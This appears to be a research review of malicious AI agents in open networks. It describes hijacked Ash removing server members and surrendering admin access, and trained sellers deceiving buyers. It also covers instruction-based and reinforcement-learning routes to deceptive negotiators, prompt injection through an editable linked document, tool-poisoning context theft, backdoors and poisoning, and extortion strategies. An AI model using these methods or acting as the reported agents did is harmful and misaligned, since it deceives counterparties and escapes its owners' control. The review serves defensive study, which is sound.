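# Deliberately malicious AI agents in open networks: how they are made, what they can do, and how to model the threat

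## What makes an AI agent deliberately malicious, and what makes a network open?

An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools and memory, that takes actions over many steps on someone's behalf. Companies and individuals have begun to let their agents deal with one another over the internet to find services, delegate work and pay for it, often with agents owned by strangers. A malicious agent is one that its builder or operator trained or instructed to harm, deceive or take from others. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, calls the study of such dangers multi-agent security and finds the research scattered across computer security, game theory, distributed systems and AI safety, with limited exchange between these fields.

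An importer might ask her agent to check last year's two hundred invoices for double payments. Her agent can't do bookkeeping, so it looks for one that can and finds a seller's agent advertising invoice auditing for $40. Her agent sends the invoices, pays, and gets back a table of made-up results. The seller built its agent to take jobs like this, return plausible figures, and keep the documents, including the bank details in them. This case is hypothetical, but the means to carry it out exist.

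The importer is the principal of the buyer's agent, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. The seller's agent has its own principal. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web search, a spreadsheet or a payment function. Memory is a store of notes and past work that the agent rereads later. A wallet is an account or blockchain address from which the agent can pay without a person pressing a button. Some payment schemes restrict its use. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the subject of *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a shopping agent receives a payment token only after presenting a signed mandate, which proves that the user authorised payment for a checkout. This protects the importer against purchases she never approved, but she did approve this one.

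Her agent found the seller through an agent directory, where agents advertise what they do and how to reach them. Some directories admit anybody. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed one that runs on public blockchains. Each entry gives an agent a number and points to a file with its description, its addresses and, optionally, its wallet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with at least one service address. According to the security notes in *ERC-8004*, the scheme can prove that a file belongs to an entry, but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are free of malice.

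Two protocols, or shared rules for messages, connect the parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an agent reaches its tools and data. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, standardises how one agent finds another, hands it a task and receives the result. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a short file that lists its skills, address and login requirements. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes a procedure in which the buyer's agent reads this card to decide whether the other agent suits the task. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the examples under each skill are more like advertising copy than technical documentation.

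The card is the weak point in the importer's case. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned the text of the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks open to a party that obeys every rule and switches on every optional safeguard. They confirmed eleven such attacks. In one, a rogue agent advertises skills it lacks, receives a task with confidential data and returns fabricated work without triggering any protocol error, because agents write their own skill lists and nobody has to vouch for them. The importer could use a signature on the card to identify the signer, but not to check whether the signer can audit invoices. Lotfi and colleagues studied the specification rather than particular agents in use, so their result shows what the rules permit but not how often anybody exploits the gap.

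### Built to harm, hijacked or misaligned

The importer could have lost her documents to an honest operator's agent in much the same way. But who is to blame, how long the trouble lasts and what would fix it depend on where the harmful behaviour came from.

A deliberately malicious agent is working as intended when it causes harm. Its builder or operator is to blame, and may have given it only a few lines of instruction or trained the model for the purpose. The harmful behaviour continues for as long as the operator runs the agent, and complaining to the operator does not stop it. Other participants can only block the agent, and it may then return under another name.

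A hijacked agent is an ordinary agent that an outsider has turned against its principal or against others. Attackers often do this by prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose the bookkeeping agent is honest, but a supplier's invoice contains a line telling any agent that reads it to send the whole batch to an outside address. The blame then falls on whoever wrote the line, and perhaps partly on an operator who gave the agent more access than the work required. How long the hijacking lasts depends on where the text is stored. *ACIArena* (2026), a test bed for injected instructions that spread between agents, covers text in an agent's instructions, its memory, its tool descriptions and its profile, which is the lasting description of its role. Text in a single instruction disappears when the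 task ends, while text in memory or the profile can affect every job until somebody deletes it. The operator will want to delete it, so the agent can be repaired, though perhaps late. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which one poisoned input copied itself through successive rounds of conversation until every agent produced what the attacker wanted.

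A misaligned agent does harm that nobody asked for, because of what it learned in training. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) offers a possible example from simulated markets for credence goods, such as repairs, where the expert knows what the customer needs and the customer does not. The expert agents' dishonesty became entrenched over repeated rounds unless the researchers gave them an explicit concern for the other side. This may not be misalignment, because an agent told to earn money may be dishonest in order to follow that instruction. If nobody ordered the dishonesty, responsibility moves to the company that trained the model and the operator who deployed it. The same fault can also appear at once in the agents of many unrelated owners, and fixing it takes retraining or better instructions rather than deleting a stray text.

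Some cases fall between these categories. Ko and colleagues mention attempts to plant backdoored models on Hugging Face, a public model repository. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An honest operator who downloads such a model is running a malicious agent and is also one of its victims. An operator who notices that an agent's unprompted lies make money, and leaves it running, has arguably adopted those lies as their own.

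Researchers also use the term "malicious agent" differently. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) include both agents that are adversarial from the moment they join and benign agents that an attacker compromises later. In *ACIArena*, a malicious agent is one with injected text in its profile. A success rate for malicious agents may therefore describe hijacked ones, whose attacker controls only text, while someone who builds an agent also chooses its model, tools and memory.

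An importer has little evidence for telling whether an outside agent is malicious, hijacked or mistaken. A2A hides the other agent's model, memory, tools and plan, and Ghumare explains that her agent gets a card, a task number and the states that the task passes through. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated market in which agents trade goods on behalf of private individuals, one seller's agent accepted an offer of $150 for a vacuum cleaner it had never held. Another had a single tablet computer and committed it to a second buyer. The researchers could check the stock records and the tested agents' recorded reasoning, but a buyer sees only the listing and the acceptance, which could be the same whether the seller's agent was a swindler, had been hijacked or had lost count of its stock. A false answer can also come from an honest agent, since Laws and colleagues include attacks in which a malicious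 agent gets an honest one to deliver it.

### Manipulation and appropriation

The invoice fraud combines two wrongs, manipulation and appropriation. Manipulation is getting another party to do what one wants through false beliefs, pressure or exploited habits rather than good reasons. Appropriation is taking money, data, credentials, computing power or work without the holder's informed consent. The seller's agent manipulated the importer's agent with a false card and so appropriated $40 and a set of documents. An agent that names a high price and refuses to lower it does neither.

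An agent can deceive others without taking anything from them. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that discuss a question until they settle on an answer. They found that a single persuasive agent that refused to give up a wrong answer could convince the rest to adopt it. The other agents keep their money and data, but the group makes a bad decision. An agent can also manipulate without lying. In one *BazaarBench* sale, the buyer faced seven requests for a phone number and six for payment in advance. Such repeated requests are pressure even if none contains a falsehood, and a buyer who refuses them loses nothing.

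An attacker can steal data without lying. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A attaches no owner or access control to a conversation's stored context, so another logged-in customer of the same service can insert a task into the importer's conversation and read what has accumulated there. Making the importer's agent more sceptical would not help, because the attacker sends it no message. Access control would help, but not against the stubborn debater, which speaks only in its turn and breaks no rule of the discussion.

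### Closed and open systems

Schroeder de Witt defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that make decisions independently, may hold private information, and interact either directly or by changing a shared environment. The agents typically vary in autonomy, pursue their own objectives or those of a principal, and adapt to one another. An agent with private information can lie about it or have it exposed. Agents can also influence each other through the shared environment without communicating directly, for instance when one posts a false review that another later reads.

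The definition covers closed, cooperative systems as well as open ones with mixed motives. A software company that runs one agent to plan, one to write code and one to review it has a closed system. Abedini and colleagues write that a single principal can enforce alignment in such a system through global instructions. If the reviewing agent misbehaves, the company can also read its logs and replace it. No single principal has this control over agents from different organisations. Ko and colleagues stress that agents with different owners often share no authority that could confirm identities or credentials, and that each organisation keeps its own logs, so nobody holds the whole record.

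Motives are mixed when the parties gain from dealing with one another but one of them could gain more at the other's expense. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market with this structure. A seller earns $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $1 by honestly selling a low-quality one. Passing off the low-quality product as the better one earns the seller $6 and loses the buyer $4. Honest trade creates value at either quality, while the deception only shifts value from buyer to seller, yet the deception pays best in a single sale with no reputation at stake. The researchers chose these amounts, so they don't measure how strong the temptation is in actual markets. The example does show why self-interest and malice are easy to confuse from outside, because a seller's agent that pursues the higher profit has a reason to lie even if nobody told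 it to.

An open network is a setting where agents of different principals interact and no single body decides who may join. A consortium that links rival firms' supply-chain agents but vets every member is therefore not open, even though its members' interests conflict. The ERC-8004 directory is open in this sense, but laboratory markets generally meet only the first condition. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment where agents search, negotiate and pay, the researchers decided who took part by supplying synthetic customers and businesses. Abedini and colleagues set out to model an open system, but gave the attacker a language model no better at reasoning than anyone else's. Experiments of this kind reproduce the conflict of interests well enough, but they are less informative about uninvited outsiders who attack with better models than their victims have.

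### Threat models and Byzantine participants

Whether a network is safe depends on the attacker, so a threat model states what is protected, from whom, and what that attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. Laws and colleagues assume an attacker that wants to cause wrong answers, run up costs or learn what other agents have stored. It sees the tasks that reach it and the skills that others advertise, and it can send any message, refuse work or stall. It cannot forge messages from other agents, and several attackers cannot collude. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) assumes that the attacker is a legitimate participant with ordinary privileges, and it also rules out collusion, as well as stolen credentials. A defence that passes a test under either model could still fail against two invoice agents that vouch for each other. Ko and colleagues point out that threat modelling traditionally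 assumes a stable set of components, whereas in an open network the set changes while the work is going on.

Computer scientists call a participant in a network Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily. It can fall silent, follow the rules for months, or send opposite messages to two neighbours. The term comes from work that Leslie Lamport and colleagues published in 1982, about generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. Schroeder de Witt counts this work among the foundations of distributed security.

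If one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones cannot be sure of reaching agreement. Suppose one general commands the other two, his lieutenants, who tell each other what order they received. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him the order was "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. In general, loyal generals can be sure of reaching agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the total, unless signatures prove who said what.

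The Byzantine assumption ignores motive, which is useful when a victim cannot tell a swindler from a hijacked or misaligned agent. But two features of the original problem fit open networks of AI agents poorly. The two-thirds rule requires a fixed list of participants, and in a network anyone can join, one attacker can add more agents. The problem also assumes that loyal generals stay loyal whatever they hear, whereas Ko and colleagues warn that an agent harmless in isolation may leak secrets or violate its owner's policy once an untrusted peer starts sending it messages. *Agent-Canary-Mas* allows for this in its threat model, which assumes that the other agents' credentials and configurations are sound, but not that the agents will interpret the messages they receive safely.

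## How is an agent made manipulative or made to steal?

A few sentences of instruction can turn an ordinary language model into a swindler's agent, so the seller in the invoice fraud does not need to be an AI developer. Changing the model itself takes more work, because the operator has to train it on examples of the desired behaviour, or let it practise on victims and reward it when one gives in. An attacker can also plant harmful behaviour in a model that other people will use, or take over an agent that somebody else already runs.

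### Instructing an ordinary model

An operator gives an agent its role in a system prompt, which the model reads before any other message. Rewriting this prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) made agents malicious with little more than two sentences. One described the agent as an expert deceiver, and the other told it to convince the rest of the group that a particular wrong answer was correct. The honest agents' prompt described them as careful problem solvers.

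In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), prompts alone produced sellers that begged, threatened or refused to yield. Against the threatening seller, the best general-purpose reasoning model tested kept a surplus of 0.139, while a buyer the researchers had trained for bargaining kept 0.501. Only the buyer had extra training, so the gap shows how much training helps a potential victim, not an attacker.

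An attacker who makes an agent malicious through its prompt needs an account with a model provider or a copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can close the account, and its model may refuse some requests. But refusals offer limited protection against fraud, because quoting a price or returning a table of figures looks like ordinary work. The agent stays malicious for as long as the attacker keeps the prompt, and the attacker can replace the prompt within minutes.

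### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. The attacker needs a set of examples and either the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. The new behaviour appears without any instruction, persists when the prompt changes, and is present in every copy of the model's file.

Fine-tuning can also change more than the trainer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave hostile or harmful replies about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code alone was therefore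 not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant betraying its user.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) summarises some of the work that followed. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a very small add-on to the model's weights. Kaczér and colleagues found that keeping a model close to its original behaviour during fine-tuning reduces the misalignment but makes the model perform worse. Someone who wants an agent that steals reliably has reason to avoid the effect, because a bookkeeping agent that volunteers hostile opinions will lose customers. The greater danger is to an honest operator who fine-tunes on badly chosen data and gets a misaligned agent without noticing.

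### Rewarding a model for what it takes from a victim

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The attacker needs a model whose weights can be changed, a way to compute the reward, and a victim for the model to practise on, usually played by another language model.

Suppose a seller's agent learns only from its own earnings. Training then looks for the weights θ that maximise

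J(θ) = E[R],

where R is what the agent earns in one negotiation and E means the average over many negotiations. A common method compares each attempt with the average earnings R̄ of a group of attempts:

change in θ ∝ E[(R − R̄) × ∇ log π(message)].

Here π(message) is the probability that the model writes a given message, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction to change the weights to make that message more likely. Training makes messages that earn more than average more frequent and those that earn less rarer. Neither formula has a term for whether the message is true or how much the buyer loses.

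Suppose a seller can get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere, and a buyer would pay at most $2. If the seller is honest, they settle on $1.50 and each gains 50 cents. If the seller claims that the rice cost $1.80, suppose 70% of buyers accept a price of $1.90 and the rest walk away. The lie then earns the seller 0.7 × 90, or 63 cents on average, so training favours it. The buyer's average gain falls to 7 cents, and their combined gain falls from a dollar to 70 cents. Lying is more profitable than honesty as long as more than about 56% of the lies end in a sale. A developer who wants an honest seller could subtract a penalty for lies, which a malicious developer leaves out. To remove the advantage of lying, the penalty would have to average more than 13 cents per lie, counting the lies that nobody catches.

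In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran this kind of training on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and simultaneous offers. The trained side was rewarded for its share of the surplus, which is the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. The other side was an untrained copy of the same model. Training the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. It also lowered the seller's honesty rating by up to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, as scored by a judge model that could see both sides' true limits. Training the buyer instead lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus and the buyer's honesty rating by 0.35. Each training run used at most the equivalent of eight graphics processors for a day, which a small criminal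 business could easily afford.

Under one of the two methods, the average price was above the most the buyer was supposed to pay. A sale in this game happens only if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, and the price is the midpoint between the two offers, so the buyer must have bid above its own limit. A simple software check that blocked such bids would have prevented the loss, whatever the seller wrote. The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles. Its messages stayed about as bland as the untrained model's, but its offers went beyond the other side's limit. This suggests that some of the effect of such training comes from harder bargaining rather than more effective deception.

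Other researchers have trained attackers to get information from agents. In *ContextLeak* (2026), the attacker publishes a tool to get other people's agents to call it and hand over their context (the conversation and data they are working with). A language model writes candidate names and descriptions for the tool, and simulated users with invented data stand in for the victims. The reward depends on whether the agent picks the tool and what it passes along. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an attacker to extract hidden system prompts from a group of agents that work under a coordinator. The coordinator rewrites each request and decides which agent receives it, so attacks that succeed against a single agent often fail against the group. The attacker has to learn wording that reaches the right agent and still works after the rewriting.

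Reinforcement learning can also remove a model's refusals. In an example from *Bait* (2026), a paper on defending against such training, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B refused a question about a cyberattack. After reinforcement learning on harmful tasks, it no longer refused the question.

It is harder to say how much training adds to a plain instruction. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models without extra training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. All of them misled the other side about their limits, with honesty ratings between about 1.0 and 1.3 where 2 is neutral, but did not profit from it. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own, the buyer still took 70% of the surplus. Training turned dishonest but ineffective bargainers into effective ones, at least for the small model the researchers trained. But the untrained agents'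 instructions did not ask them to deceive anybody. None of these experiments tested two copies of one model against the same victims, with one copy trained for profit and the other told to cheat as well as it can. That comparison matters to defenders because, if the instructed copy did nearly as well, limiting access to training would do little to stop fraud.

### Shaping a partner that learns

The seller above treats the buyer's behaviour as fixed. If the buyer also learns from experience, an attacker can try to influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

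*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both lose 1 point if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. The paper's naive learner plays a long series of rounds, then adjusts its strategy slightly in whatever direction would have scored better against the partner's last strategy. Two naive learners typically end up defecting against each other.

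The shaper plays a larger game, in which one step is a whole series of rounds. Its three parts are:

- The meta-state is the pair of strategies that the two players used in the previous series.
- The meta-action is the strategy that the shaper chooses for the next series.
- The meta-reward is the shaper's total payoff in that series.

The shaper learns to maximise the sum of these rewards over 100 series, while the partner keeps adjusting. It can therefore accept a poor result now if this moves the partner towards a strategy that is easier to exploit later.

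The shaper averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation. The learner averaged −2.14, worse than if both had always defected. The shaper first played tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, until the learner became cooperative. It then switched between defection and a strategy that rewarded cooperation only slightly, and the learner adjusted too slowly. When two shapers trained against each other, they settled close to tit-for-tat and scored about −1 each.

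Schroeder de Witt notes that the shaper does not need to know its partner's learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the shaper could see its partner's current strategy, which a stranger on a network could not. Lu and colleagues removed this advantage in a game where two players collect coins on a small grid and can take each other's coins. The shaper saw only earlier play and still scored 44.26, while its learning partner scored −24.62.

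### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Lu and colleagues also trained a shaper against a partner that always found the best reply to the shaper's next strategy. The shaper could no longer succeed by outpacing its partner, but it still averaged −0.71. Its strategy resembled one that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

Press and Dyson proved that one player can fix the relation between the two average scores, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that simple strategies, which look only at the previous round, are enough for this. In the case of extortion, the relation is

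own score − P = χ × (other's score − P),

where P is the payoff when both defect. The extortion factor χ (chi) says how much more than P the extorter gets for each point that the partner gets above P. At χ = 1 both get the same, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* identifies this case with tit-for-tat.

*Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives the most common payoffs as 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, an extorter with χ = 3 can enforce its relation by cooperating with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected and 0 after both defected.

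If the partner always cooperates, the extorter ends up defecting in 4 of every 11 rounds. The partner averages 7/11 × 3 = 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73. These scores lie 0.91 and 2.73 above P, a ratio of three. The same calculation for less cooperative partners gives:

| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's average | Extorter's average |
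|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner that considers only its own score will learn to cooperate fully, because each step toward cooperation raises that score. It still gets far less than the 3 points it would get with a fair partner. The extorter doesn't need to lie or have access to the partner's software, and an observer who saw only the partner would see its score improve.

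The partner's only leverage is to refuse to cooperate, which lowers its own score by 0.91 points per round and the extorter's by 2.73. If the extorter also adapts, continued refusal may force better terms, and *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

Extorters also do badly against each other. If both enforce χ = 3, each one's gain above P must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. An extorter that meets tit-for-tat also ends at 1, because tit-for-tat equalises their scores and equal scores satisfy the extorter's relation only at P. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating get 3 each. Where successful strategies spread, extorters therefore do worse as they become common, and they cannot establish themselves among tit-for-tat players. Adami and Hintze showed in 2013 that strategies of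 this family are not evolutionarily stable and give way to less coercive ones. They found an exception for extorters that can recognise each other and cooperate among themselves, but the advantage lasts only until others learn to imitate or block the signal they use.

This reply is weaker for an open network, where a swindler's agents do not have to multiply by outcompeting others. Their owner decides how many to run and can give them a way to recognise each other. Extortion can also work on people. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate computer strategy earned more than a generous one against human subjects when the game was long enough and the subjects knew that they faced a computer. Under those conditions, more than half of the extorters finished above the score for mutual cooperation. Knight, Harper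 and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that most studies test extortion against one chosen set of opponents, so conclusions about whether it works depend on who else is playing.

### Shaping language models

The players in these games were small programs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the experiment with two copies of Gemma 2, Google's language model with about two billion parameters. Each copy read a description of the game and answered with a single letter. The partner updated its weights after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five such series and could read a running count of past outcomes. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection with 1 point each. When one player was a shaper, it scored 3.96 and its partner scored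 0.10.

This is worse for the partner than extortion, because the partner would have done better by always defecting. Extra information alone did not produce this result. An ordinary learner that received a summary of the current series failed to shape its partner, although it had less information than the shaper, whose count covered all five series. Shaping is not harmful in itself. In a game where two hunters gain most by hunting a stag together, a shaper raised both players' average payoff from 1.30 to about 3.96.

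Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this one small model, in games with two moves and no conversation. The shaper's partner also kept training on their interactions. An attacker cannot shape an agent this way if its weights stay fixed, so the importer's agent would be vulnerable to this method only if its developer retrained it on its past deals. An agent that keeps notes on earlier deals also changes with experience, but the experiments do not show whether an attacker can shape it through those notes.

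### Harm as a by-product of training

Developers can produce a manipulative model without intending to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem. In a milder case, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that flattered users. The company later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

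El and Zou studied competition for an audience. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful throughout. Twenty simulated readers with different biographies compared two versions of each text, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version most readers preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. A separate model then checked the texts for false product claims, disinformation and other harms.

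Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Under the variant, the share of Llama's pitches with false claims rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%. The paper's abstract reports this increase alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain came from the simpler method, which raised false claims by only 5.7%. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled for Qwen, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, but fell for Llama, from 7.78% to 5.53%.

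Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen's false product claims rose by more than half under the simpler method, but its pitches won almost no extra sales. Training on what readers like can evidently make a model less truthful, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task. El and Zou checked only one case with human participants, who shared the simulated readers' preference and chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

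These models were misaligned rather than malicious, since nobody asked them to lie. An operator who wants a dishonest seller could deliberately train a model the same way, then use the instructions, which still require honesty, as an excuse.

### Planting a backdoor

A swindler who runs an agent has little need for a backdoor, because the agent can cheat from the start. Backdoors are more useful against people who run someone else's model. To plant one, the attacker has to tamper with the training data or publish a finished model for others to download, as some have tried to do on Hugging Face.

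The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on harmless answers, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they appeared safe while keeping the backdoor. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the study doesn't show how easily an outsider could insert one.

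Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number hardly grew with the size of the model or its training data. This backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the result may not extend to behavior as complex as stealing from customers. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they could detect sleeper agents from their internal activity, though only in models they had built for the purpose.

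Attackers may not have to alter an agent's model. Some experimental systems let agents exchange internal numerical signals instead of text, through a link that developers train separately. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker who supplied 10% of the link's training data made the system more willing to carry out harmful requests. The attack needed no trigger and left both agents' weights unchanged. In a system of two agents, accuracy on a mathematics test fell by only 1.4 percentage points, so an operator who checked only performance might miss the change. In a different arrangement of agents, accuracy fell by 44.8 points.

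### Turning someone else's agent

To hijack an agent, an attacker needs only a way to give it text to read, not their own model, training data or processors. The owner pays for the model and has already given the agent access to email, files and other agents.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers interacted with six agents for two weeks and tried to break them. The agents had email accounts, memory they could edit, and access to a chat server they shared with people and other agents. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to such tools.

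A researcher who did not own the agent Ash suggested that they write a constitution for the chat server together. Ash agreed and saved in its memory a link to the document, which was on a public website where the researcher could keep editing it. He later added special days with rules for how agents should behave, including a "security test day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. When he asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash tried to carry out the rule and sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email. Shapira and colleagues describe attempts but no successful shutdown. Ash did act on a list of banned members in the same document, removing people from the server, including one of the researchers. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

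Ash's model and system software were unchanged, and the researcher never had the owner's password. His control would have lasted until somebody removed the link. He could issue new orders by editing the linked page, without sending Ash a suspicious message. A saved copy of the agreed text would not have let him do this. Shapira and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text and have no reliable way to tell them apart.

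The agents resisted many cruder attempts. One agent refused to broadcast a disguised message meant to spread from agent to agent, and dismissed more than a dozen variations on fake administrator commands. But when a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. It had detected the same impersonation in a channel where it could see the earlier conversation. These are single cases under permissive conditions, with no restrictions on the agents' tools and, for some agents, full control of the machine. They show that such takeovers can happen, but not how often attacks succeed. A refusal in one trial also does not mean that the next attempt would fail.

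## How does a malicious agent manipulate other agents?

An attacker who cannot change another party's model can still influence what that party's agent reads. In the invoice fraud, the seller's agent could mislead the importer's agent about its qualifications by claiming a bookkeeping certificate it does not hold, which targets the agent's beliefs. It could exploit the agent's social habits by demanding an answer within a minute, posing as an official or getting other agents to vouch for it. It could target the agent's instructions through prompt injection, for instance by hiding a command in a sample report. The seller could also change the agent's surroundings, without any message passing between the two agents, by planting false reviews on the websites that the importer's agent consults before it hires anyone.

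Attacks often combine these methods. Three accounts that vouch for one another plant a false belief by exploiting a habit of trusting agreement. The distinction still matters for defence, because a precaution against one method may not stop another. The importer's agent could check a certificate with its issuer and refuse all orders from strangers, but neither precaution removes a false review.

### Why helpful agents are easy to manipulate

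*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that models usually learn in training to be helpful and comply with requests, which causes trouble when they deal with parties they cannot trust. Requests in training mostly come from the person the model is supposed to serve, but on an open network they may come from a stranger, who then benefits from the model's helpfulness.

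Each kind of manipulation exploits a different effect of this training. A user who says that a meeting is off wants the calendar changed, so a helpful model learns to accept facts it cannot check. People tend to reward agreement, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update, so the model also learns to give way to those who insist. It learns to follow instructions, and may do so even when they come from an email or a web page. When its principal asks for a summary of several sources, it reports what they contain, including whatever an attacker put there. This explanation fits the results of Chugh and colleagues, but they did not test it by comparing models with and without such training.

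Developers can't prevent manipulation by making agents refuse everything, because an agent that distrusts every message cannot do legitimate tasks such as hiring a bookkeeper. Too much courtesy also wastes messages. In one of Chugh and colleagues' tests, two honest GPT-5.4 agents exchanged an average of 162 messages about a single half-hour meeting, because they kept confirming and thanking each other after they had booked it.

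### False facts, threats and excuses

The tests involved meetings between a professor and students or teaching assistants at a fictional university. Each agent ran on OpenClaw and had access to its principal's calendar. In one configuration, all agents used GPT-5.4, and in the other, the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8.

To test deception, the researchers had one agent falsely tell another that its principal's existing appointment had been cancelled. The attack succeeded if the victim gave up the appointment and accepted the attacker's time. To test social pressure, they put the professor's agent in a group with two students' agents. One agent threatened to report its victim for discrimination unless the victim dropped an earlier commitment and took a particular slot.

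| Attack | Success rate, all agents GPT-5.4 | Success rate, professor's agent Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a discrimination complaint | 30% | 10% |
| Professor's agent deceives student's agent | 100% | 30% |
| Student's agent deceives professor's agent | 100% | 20% |

The false fact worked far better than the threat on GPT-5.4. A threat is easier to recognise as hostile than routine news of a cancelled appointment. Without an attacker, a professor's agent and one student's agent found a time and kept all earlier commitments in 90% to 100% of runs, so general incompetence does not explain the lost appointments.

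These percentages rest on very few trials. Chugh and colleagues report ten runs per condition for their tests with honest agents. They do not say how many runs they did for the attacks, but the rates are all multiples of 10%, which would fit ten runs each. If there were ten, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%, and a result of 20% with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The difference between 30% and 10% for the threat could easily be due to chance.

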